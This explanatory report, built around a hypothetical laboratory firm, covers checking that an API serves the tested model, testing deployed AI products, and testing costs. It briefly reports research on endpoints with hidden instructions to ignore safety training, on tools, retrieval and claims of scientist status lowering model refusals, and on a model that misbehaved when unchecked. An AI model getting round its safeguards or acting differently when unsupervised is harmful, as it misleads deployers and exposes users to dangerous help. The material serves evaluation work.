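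After a clean audit, the laboratory firm may claim that its assistant rarely invented results in the situations and with the instructions the firm tested. If the assistant sometimes shows a fault, and adding the line about a benchmark doesn't change how often, the firm can trust the measured rate a little more. It still can't claim that the assistant has no hidden faults. This evidence may be enough while a scientist reads each answer and can question a suspicious control experiment. It is a much weaker basis for letting the assistant order supplies with nobody checking, because that is the condition under which Kane and colleagues' models misbehaved.

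## Checking that the model served is the model that was tested

The provider's system card and the laboratory firm's own tests describe a system as it was on particular dates. The firm's software will keep requesting the model by the same name for months, but the system supplied under that name may change, and the test results would then no longer describe the product the firm sells.

### How a test result expires

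Many providers sell dated versions of a model so that customers can stay on the one they tested, but a provider can still replace the model behind a dated name. In 2025 a paying customer complained on Google's developer forum that a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had become worse and now wrote like the current production model. The reply, in the thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, confirmed that requests for the old version now went to the production model. Another user, H_Express, had already complained that Google had not officially said whether dated versions stay fixed.

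Providers can also send only some requests to a different model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding tool Codex passes requests that look like suspicious hacking to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI may reroute everything an account sends if its requests are flagged repeatedly. In *Ask HN* (2026), a customer noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different, then turned on logging and found that the responses named GPT-5.2 as the model.

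Compression is harder to notice. A provider can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer bits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several open-weight models with their 8-bit versions. Llama 3 70B's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 78.2% to 77.8%, and classifiers trained to tell the two versions' answers apart did no better than guessing. The researchers warn that such changes might still affect safety.

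The model can also stay the same while its filters change, as when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a dishonest reseller of model access can charge companies for an expensive model and serve them a cheaper one. The reseller could also add hidden instructions that get around the safeguards, and then the provider's safety results wouldn't apply even if the model were the right one.

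### Two cases that customers noticed

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes took so long to reason that the screen seemed frozen. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful. On April 16, it instructed the model to write more briefly, which made its code worse. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

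Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. One test showed a 3% drop, but only after Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing individual lines of the instructions. Meanwhile, a customer, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. According to InfoQ (2026), the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match Anthropic's explanation, though the explanation doesn't confirm every claim. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

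Anthropic says its API was unaffected. The laboratory firm would have avoided these problems if its software had called the API directly, but not if it had built the assistant with the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit that the changes also affected.

Three overlapping faults degraded Anthropic's API in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, misconfigured servers corrupted some answers, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

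None of these six causes involved new weights. A customer who could have verified the weights would have found nothing wrong in either case.

### Testing whether two endpoints behave alike

An endpoint is the address at which a model answers requests. Comparing two endpoints' answers word for word doesn't work as a test of whether they serve the same model, because differences in hardware and software can change the wording even with deliberate randomness turned off. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services running two open-weight models, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies.

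A statistical test allows for this variation. The null hypothesis here is that, for every prompt, both endpoints would give any particular answer with the same probability. The tester collects answers and computes a statistic, a number that tends to be larger if the endpoints differ. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the tester raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and the power is the chance of an alarm when it is false. Lowering the threshold raises both.

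Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one answer from the endpoint for each of 100 ordinary prompts and generate 100 answers to each prompt with their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next words its words come. Let r be the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, with ties broken at random. If the models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the n values of r in ascending order, the statistic is

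ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

which grows as the values depart from an even spread. The researchers raise an alarm if identical models would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time.

They averaged the test's power over every share of substituted answers from none to all. A test that could not detect substitution would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Theirs scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, but only 0.05 for 8-bit versions of two of them. It scored at least 0.86 on the change that would worry a deployer most, a substitute with hidden instructions to ignore its safety training.

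When the test was tried on Llama 3.2 3B from two commercial services, it raised an alarm 96% of the time for one and 99% for the other. This doesn't prove either service was cheating, because an honest service may use different settings from the tester's.

### API-TAIL and honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this problem. Its composite null hypothesis is that the endpoint serves the claimed model under some legitimate configuration unknown to the tester. Configurations can differ, for example, in temperature (how much randomness the service allows), repetition penalties and default instructions.

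The tester first runs each answer from the endpoint through a local copy of the claimed model. At each token, the copy gives the surprisal s, the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that appeared. It also gives the average surprisal H and the variance σ² to expect if the model had written the token itself. The score for the whole answer at temperature T is

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

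An answer with a high z is one the claimed model would be unlikely to write.

Next, the tester chooses the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this step removes much of their effect, while occasional answers from another model still stand out.

Finally, the tester counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran their own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that audits of an honest provider exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200. If a provider substitutes 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200 come from another model, and at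 least eight of the 200 must have z above 3 to raise an alarm.

They tried the test on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model and on artificial mixtures in which another model had written some of the answers. In the table, the substitute for Qwen is the previous release of the same model, and the substitute for Gemma is another model in the Gemma family that is cheaper to run.

| Claimed model and longest answer | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power against 10% substitution, 200 requests |
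|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

Across all 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, the median power was 99%, and 13 combinations reached at least 69%. Doubling the number of requests raised the lowest figure in the table from 33% to 62%. But when the previous Qwen release came from its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

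Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank-based test to the same set of configurations. On short answers, it had no power to detect any of the substitutes in the table at a 10% substitution rate, because a threshold high enough to pass every honest configuration also passed the substitution. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Zhu and colleagues designed their test for a tester who knows the correct settings. API-TAIL is the better choice for a tester who doesn't know them.

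A deployer should also check which configurations API-TAIL accepts as legitimate. These include some compressed weights by design. Tolerating some compression may be reasonable in a billing dispute, but a safety result for the full model may not hold for the compressed one. The test was much better at detecting hidden instructions. It flagged one endpoint, whose documentation says it adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

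### Closed models

Both tests need a local copy of the claimed model, which a tester can have only if the weights are public. The laboratory firm rents a closed model, so it can't use either.

A company that buys access through a reseller can compare the reseller with the provider's official endpoint. Miao and colleagues ask five simple questions 50 times each, such as asking the model to pick a number, letter or colour from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the counts help identify the model. A chi-squared test compares the reseller's counts on each question with stored counts from the official endpoint, and another formula combines the five results. For the four models they studied most closely, this method was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost at most five cents per audit. But changes to settings can also trigger an alarm, and a reseller that recognised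 the questions could send them to the real model.

If the firm buys directly from the provider, it can only compare today's outputs with its own earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this for 189 endpoints by sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities of the possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes (0.86 per endpoint per year), 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers they asked didn't reply. Two others said they couldn't share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

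Monitoring 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years revealed no changes. The reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, so the result is compatible with each endpoint changing once every two or three years.

Many providers of closed models no longer reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the text. They look for prompts on which a model, at its lowest temperature, varies between two or more first words. A tiny change in the weights tends to favor one of those words, and the model then gives it every time. But an unchanged model choosing evenly between two words will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so testing one prompt with three samples would cause far too many false alarms. They therefore used up to five prompts per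 endpoint and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

In 23 days they found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. The changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts models, confirmed that one of these was a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year at the low prices of the models they watched. The method fails where a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first word the model produces.

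These comparisons can't show that the firm's first recording came from the model in the system card. They would also miss a change to a biology filter, since the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger such a filter.

### A routine for the laboratory firm

The firm should request a dated version of the model if the provider sells one, and keep everything else it controls constant, including reasoning effort, temperature, its own instructions and the version of any software kit. It should also log the model name returned with each answer. This is free and reveals any rerouting the provider reports, but not a substitution the provider hides.

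The firm then needs a fixed set of test questions, for example 200 harmless troubleshooting problems with known answers. Keeping them private makes a provider less likely to train a model on them. The firm should add a separate set of harmless questions close to the edge of what the biology filter blocks, including some that it blocked during the original tests. If the filter suddenly lets most of those blocked questions through, the provider may have loosened it. The firm should run both sets several times in the week of its main safety tests, to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

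After that it could run the questions every week, and whenever the provider announces a change. Suppose the assistant normally gets 20 of the 200 questions wrong. If every question were equally hard, an unchanged model would get 28 or more wrong in about 4.3% of runs. If the company treated 28 or more wrong answers as an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weekly runs would be 1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵², or about 90%.

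The firm could raise the threshold to 35 wrong answers, or keep it at 28 and repeat the run after every alarm, acting only if the second run also reaches 28. The last column below assumes the true error rate has risen from 10% to 15%.

| Rule for acting | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of noticing the change within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 28 or more wrong in one run | 90% | 99% |
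| 35 or more wrong in one run | 4% | 56% |
| 28 or more wrong in two runs in a row | 9% | 92% |

Repeating the run is the best of the three options, and while nothing changed, the firm would need only two or three extra runs a year. Smaller changes take much longer to find. If the error rate rose by only three percentage points, the firm would need about five months to have a 95% chance of noticing. Monitoring real conversations may reveal such a change sooner.

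A confirmed alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the change. The firm should check the logged model name and the provider's changelog, ask the provider, and repeat the most important safety tests before relying on the old results again. It should also repeat these tests at fixed intervals even when there is no alarm, because a change may go undetected.

### Proving which model answered

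Secure hardware could provide more direct evidence. The tester would publish the results with a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. The provider would then run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects code and data from tampering. The hardware would hash the weights it loaded and sign a statement of the result, called an attestation. The customer's software would check the signature and compare the two hashes, without the provider having to reveal the weights.

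The technology is fast enough, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%, and increased the time to the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The larger obstacle is that providers have to offer the service. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

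An attestation covers only what the hardware measures. An attestation of the weights alone, without the instructions, filters and surrounding software, would have missed all three changes to Claude Code. If it covered all of these, each routine software update would produce a new hash, and somebody would have to decide whether the old safety results still applied.

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware. A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights. But Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Even at two minutes each, one proof for each of the firm's 200,000 monthly conversations would take about 6,700 hours of computing. In principle, the provider could commit to its answers and prove only those that the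 customer picks at random afterwards. About 30 checks would usually be enough to catch a provider that used a different model for 10% of its answers. Another method, TOPLOC, takes less computing because it uses a compact fingerprint of the computation instead of a full proof, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

The laboratory firm can't add any of these from its side of the interface, but it can ask its provider for attestation, or at least for a written promise to announce changes to the model, filters and default settings before they take effect.

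## Testing the finished product

An unchanged model is only one part of what the laboratory firm sells. The firm's instructions, its customers' documents and its ordering tool can each change how the assistant behaves, and the firm can test them together before customers rely on the assistant.

### What a deployer can test better than its provider

The firm knows which laboratories hold accounts and what they ask about, and it decides what the assistant may read and do. It also has a better idea of how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong guess about a dying cell culture might waste a week, while a wrong order could bring in a chemical the laboratory can't store safely. A provider that sells one model to thousands of companies can't set a sensible limit for either mistake.

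Testing the model alone is a poor substitute for testing the finished product. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, by the AI testing company Resaro, reports that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented answers depending on the prompts and subject matter of the system around it. Techedt's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* reports that Resaro and the organisation Partnership on AI have also concluded that vendors' benchmark scores and demonstrations don't reliably predict performance in real use. Resaro earns money from such testing, but academic experiments support the same conclusion.

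The firm's one disadvantage is that it may fail to identify the risks of its own changes if it knows too little about the underlying model, as Williams and colleagues point out. For example, it might see that a new instruction made the assistant more willing to answer without learning why.

### How tools, instructions and retraining change safety

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matching harmful requests, once in a plain chat and once with tools that could, for example, wire money or change a student's grade. With tools, the models made an unsafe tool call for between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The requests in the tool version were worded slightly differently because they named a tool to use, which may explain part of the gap. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may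 do better.

Commercial models show a smaller effect in the same direction. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, sent harmful requests with pictures to 11 models, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in. Every model failed to refuse a larger share of requests when it had tools. The failure rate rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to about as many failures as a real one, so the content of the tool's results doesn't seem to be the main cause. The researchers suspect that tool results bury the original request. Repeating the request just before the model's final answer reduced the failure rate by 7.6%, and the laboratory firm could easily try this.

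Giving a model a tool may change how it refuses requests, even if it never uses the tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusal appears once the model can see a tool, before anyone tells it to act. Document search, which the firm's assistant depends on, can have a similar effect. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models consistently refused less when they could retrieve information, and that safety instructions only partly reversed this.

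Instructions can make a model's behavior more or less safe. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, safety reminders cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised that share from 25% to 49% for a Mistral model, but slightly lowered it for three of the other models.

The laboratory firm might want to tell the model that all its users are trained scientists. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested similar statements on cybersecurity tasks, such as that the user was on a security team. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without such a statement and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the wording. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but helped with fewer legitimate ones. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. The firm therefore can't predict how its statement will affect the new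 model, even if it tested the statement on the old one.

Retraining is even less predictable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that two small models both complied with more harmful requests after being trained on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers. In the most extreme case, repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 73% to 82%. A company that retrains a model should therefore test the exact version it will sell.

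Studies of medical retraining seem to contradict each other. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that unsafe responses rose from 1.6% to 61.2% in a Llama model with UltraMedical training, but only to 4.8% in another medical version. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical training consistently improved safety. The two studies may have used different versions, and they addressed different questions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) warns that conclusions about retraining can change with the choice of benchmark and grader. A published score for another company's medical assistant would therefore be little help to the laboratory firm.

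### From a list of harms to a limited release

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends starting with how people will use the product and what could go wrong. The laboratory firm's list would include invented results, help with a weapon, bad orders and leaks of one customer's data to another. The firm should set an acceptable failure rate for each harm before testing. IMDA allows a company to change its thresholds afterwards, but only with evidence and a written record, so that nobody quietly loosens them to get a pass.

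The next job is to list everything the assistant can reach and remove what it doesn't need. For the firm, the result might look like this:

| What the assistant can reach | What could go wrong | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's documents | One laboratory's data appears in another's answer | Separates the document stores, then tests with planted data |
| The open web | A page contains hidden instructions that the model follows | Removes access |
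| Email | Confidential results leave the laboratory | Removes access |
| The ordering system | The assistant orders something dangerous or useless | Lets it draft orders but not send them |
| The user, through its answers | The user gets dangerous help or an invented result | Tests, because the product can't work without answers |

The firm then tests whatever remains, using the same software and settings as the live product. For actions, it can often use fixed rules instead of unreliable graders. Gupta and colleagues checked tool calls with 20 such rules, some of which look for a missing or fake authorisation. The firm could write similar rules to flag any draft order that lacks an approval number, exceeds a spending limit or names an unapproved supplier. These rules can raise false alarms. In the experiment, they flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

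IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but 50 clean results only suggest that the failure rate is below about 6%. IMDA also wrongly states in its kit that roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. Testing 10,000 independent prompts has only a 63% chance of revealing such a failure, and reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

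If the tests go well, the firm can move a few customers to the new version. With 5% of its traffic, it would see 10,000 conversations in a month, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations should appear about ten times, though somebody still has to notice it. Experienced scientists are the safest first users because they catch more of the model's errors, but for the same reason, a trial with them will probably go better than one with new technicians. Before it moves everyone, the firm should include some less experienced users and have a biologist review their conversations.

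After release, the firm should log the model name, the version of the instructions, the documents retrieved, every tool call and who approved each order. Users also need an easy way to report a bad answer, because the firm can't tell from a log that a plausible control experiment never took place. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after any significant change to the model, the instructions or the product's other systems. It warns that rewording the instructions to fix one fault can cause another, so the firm should rerun all the tests after such a fix and add some new ones.

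### Lessons from Singapore's pilot

Much of IMDA's advice comes from a pilot that began in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, paired 17 companies and public bodies that had deployed AI products with 16 testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). The products included an airport chatbot, a candidate-screening tool and a summariser of hospital reports. Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content.

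Thirteen of the 17 pairs reported difficulty finding suitable test data, the most common problem. Ready-made benchmarks rarely suited a particular product, so most testers wrote their own cases or generated them with a model, and typically ran a few hundred. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours.

The tests at Changi General Hospital show why a deployer should test the steps inside its product as well as the final answer. The hospital's assistant summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with a specialist's. It then checked separately whether the model had extracted the right facts, and whether those facts led to the recommendation under a standard medical decision tree. A summary could score well for overall quality even if it gave the wrong number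 of polyps, which might make it useless. The laboratory firm could likewise check whether its assistant retrieved the right protocol, and then judge the advice.

Safeguards also had to be tailored to each product. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*, an account of a November 2025 meeting, reports that a company testing a customer-service chatbot found it couldn't copy filters from one product to another. That chatbot went through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which succeeded the pilot in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

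The pilot is good evidence of how companies test, but it doesn't show how safe their products were, because the organisers chose not to see the results. Only three of the 17 products used a model to direct a series of actions, so the pilot offers little guidance on an assistant that orders supplies.

Some companies sell tools that automate part of this work. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes one that turns a written policy into test prompts and grades the answers. Contreras, who works for the company behind the tool, used 25 prompts per policy. The laboratory firm could start with such a tool, but 25 prompts are fewer than IMDA's minimum for even a narrow topic.

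### Comparing the product with the bare model

Anyone can buy access to the bare model, so when testing for deliberate misuse, the firm should start by asking what help its product gives an attacker beyond what the model already gives. If an attacker can get the same help directly from the provider, withholding the product would prevent little harm.

A firm could compare the bare model with the finished assistant by sending both the same 500 requests that the assistant should decline. It would need the provider's permission to send them. The firm should use the same model version for both, alternate between them in case the service changes during the test, and hide from the graders which system wrote each answer.

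Suppose the bare model gives 5 harmful answers and the product gives 20, with 3 prompts producing harmful answers from both.

| | Bare model harmful | Bare model harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Product harmful | 3 | 17 |
| Product harmless | 2 | 478 |

Only the 19 prompts on which the systems differed help to show which is worse. If the product made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would be

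p = 2 × (1 + 19 + 171) / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.0007

The three numbers in brackets count the ways that 0, 1 or 2 of the 19 prompts could go against the bare model alone, and the factor of 2 accounts for an equally uneven split in the other direction. This is an exact McNemar test, which allows for randomness in a model's answers but assumes that the prompts are independent rather than rewordings of one question.

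The product's harmful-answer rate is three percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.7 points. This is the increase on prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, so the firm can't apply it to its 200,000 monthly conversations. The test also needs a minimum number of prompts on which the systems differ. If they differ on only five, and the product is worse on all five, p is still 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

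To find the cause, the firm can use the design that Takehi and colleagues used to separate the effect of tools from the effect of the prompt's structure. It would run all 500 prompts on four versions of the assistant: one with both the sentence about trained scientists and the ordering tool, one with only the sentence, one with only the tool, and one with neither. Retesting only the 17 prompts that got bad answers would take fewer runs but would be misleading, because some of those answers were probably bad by chance and would improve without any change to the assistant.

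The baseline should be what the public can get without the product. Someone who buys the bare model can also type that they are a trained scientist. If the model then gives the same 20 harmful answers, the product adds much less danger than the first comparison suggested. If Anthropic gave the firm access to Mythos, the right baseline would still be Fable, because that is the model the public can buy. The product could also add danger without changing any answers, because all its users reach the model through the firm's account, which may make it harder for the provider to spot and block one bad user.

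This comparison can detect danger that the product adds, but not danger it shares with the bare model. If both gave the same 100 harmful answers and did not differ on any other prompt, the test would find no difference. The firm would need separate evidence on those 100 answers, mostly from the provider or from testers with deeper access.

For accidental harm, the firm should measure the product's total failure rate rather than how much the product adds to the bare model's failure rate. A scientist who trusts a control experiment that the product made up has been misled, even if the bare model would have made it up too.

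### What bank supervisors expect of vendor models

Banks have long bought models they couldn't fully inspect, for example to estimate credit losses. In 2011, a letter from US bank supervisors, known as SR 11-7, set out how to manage the risks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that letter in April.

Under the new guidance, a bank should validate a vendor's model, or have an outside party do so, even if the vendor keeps its code, data and methods secret. The bank should learn what it can about the design and the development data, compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. It should also do further analysis if it extends the model beyond its original use. The laboratory firm is in a similar position as it considers letting a question-answering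 assistant order supplies.

The guidance is a limited precedent for AI assistants, however. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on such models. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

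The comparison also works better for some harms than for others. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, so it can check a vendor's predictions without seeing the code. The laboratory firm can similarly check troubleshooting advice by asking customers whether it worked. It can't check the risk of biological attacks this way, because it would have to wait for attacks to succeed.

### Whether strict permissions are enough

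A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that the firm needs none of this knowledge about the model. An assistant without permission to send orders can't send a bad one, however capable or deceptive the model is. A spending limit in ordinary software works just as well against a model that recognises tests or hides its abilities, and the firm can check the limit without understanding the model. For any harm that requires an action, removing permission to take that action protects better than thousands of tests that find no problem.

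The assistant's answers can cause harm even without tools, and the firm can't remove those answers. Instructions for growing a pathogen are dangerous on their own, and an invented result can ruin an experiment even if the assistant has no access to the ordering system.

Human approval also works less well than it seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant drafts 1,000 orders a month, 1% of them are wrong, and the approver catches 90% of the errors, so one wrong order a month gets through. If a new model gets 10% of the drafts wrong and the approver still catches 90% of the errors, ten get through. The approver may also catch a smaller share if the new model justifies its orders more convincingly, perhaps by citing a stock level it made up. The firm has to measure the model's error rate to know whether one approver is enough.

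If a bank must use a model before it has finished validating it, the bank guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, while paying more attention to its limitations. The laboratory firm could do the same by letting the new model draft orders only from a list of routine supplies, with a low spending limit and a scientist approving each order. The firm would then need to know much less about the model before starting, and it would learn from the rejected drafts how often the model gets orders wrong.

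## What testing costs and what a small firm can afford

Testing an AI product can cost from a few dollars to several hundred thousand. The price depends mostly on how many steps the model takes in each test and how much of the work people have to do.

### Running and grading the tests

Testing a model with short questions costs almost nothing. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports spending $5.35 on 16,564 calls to eight inexpensive models. Testing agents costs far more because a single task can take dozens of steps, each requiring at least one call to the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the June 2026 cost of running three leading models once through each of five sets of tasks. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, cost between $715 and $935. Across all five sets, the cost of a pass ranged from $64 to $2,270. A team that reruns a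 whole set after every change to its agent's instructions pays this each time.

Even a well-funded research group has to leave some tests out. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks for about $40,000. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on one set of web-browsing tasks because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. On the same tasks, one combination of model and browser software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. A small trial run can keep a firm from choosing the expensive combination.

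Long real-world experiments fall in the same range. The iPhone app described earlier cost about $1,000, but Kapoor and colleagues report that developing it cost only $25. Nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app. They say an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) cost about $20,000.

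Grading adds to the cost of testing. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) assumes that an AI grader increases token use by 60%. That covers grading each answer once, but researchers often regrade the same answers with other models or other questions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) puts the cost of regrading all its AI-run audits with two models at $9,000 to $17,000. Providers offer discounts for work that can wait, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives the standard discount as 50%.

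### Paying for people and laboratories

Writing good test questions can cost much more than running them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares its own AI-written questions with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, for which experienced workers wrote and reviewed the tasks. The roughly 2,150 AI-written questions cost less than $1,000 in total, or under 47 cents each. The paper estimates that GDPval cost $566,296, or about $430 per task, assuming five reviews of nearly two hours each at ordinary wages. The researchers have low to medium confidence in this estimate and think the true cost was probably higher. At $430 each, the laboratory firm's 50 troubleshooting problems would cost $21,500, more than twice its budget.

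Testing whether a model helps people do physical laboratory work costs even more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use AI models. They attempted tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

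Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000. The firm's $10,000 would pay for three participants. Hong and colleagues also needed a laboratory at the second of four biological safety levels, safety training, approval from an ethics board, and models with their safety classifiers switched off.

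Even this study was too small. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. A cheaper version would probably give a less certain answer.

### What gets cheaper and what money can't buy

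*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on several benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. Grading should therefore become cheaper for a deployer if an older level of ability is good enough for it, but testing each new leading model may not.

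Firms can save on long tests by stopping some runs early. Shi and colleagues trained a program to predict from an agent's early steps whether it would succeed, and stopped the run once the prediction reached a high enough confidence level. This removed 13% to 26% of the steps, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. That is accurate enough for comparing two versions of a product, but it is a poor way to look for a dangerous capability, because a run that would reveal one may look likely to fail until late. Firms can also save by using fewer questions, but *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that very small subsets may become outdated as models improve.

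Some obstacles to testing, such as a developer's safeguards, remain however much the firm spends. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 through Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Anthropic's safeguards intervened on 9% of the questions, and a weaker model answered those instead. The Decoder notes that customers still pay for rerouted requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers who didn't switch on this rerouting got a refusal.

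Expertise and time can also be scarce. AISI's hardest cyber test was cheap to run but took months to build. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that an evaluation of six models cost $363, less than a researcher's pay for a day. The constraint was time, since the slowest model took 25 hours. Kapoor and colleagues note that open-ended tasks need reviewers who know the subject and have plenty of time, which limits who can run such tests.

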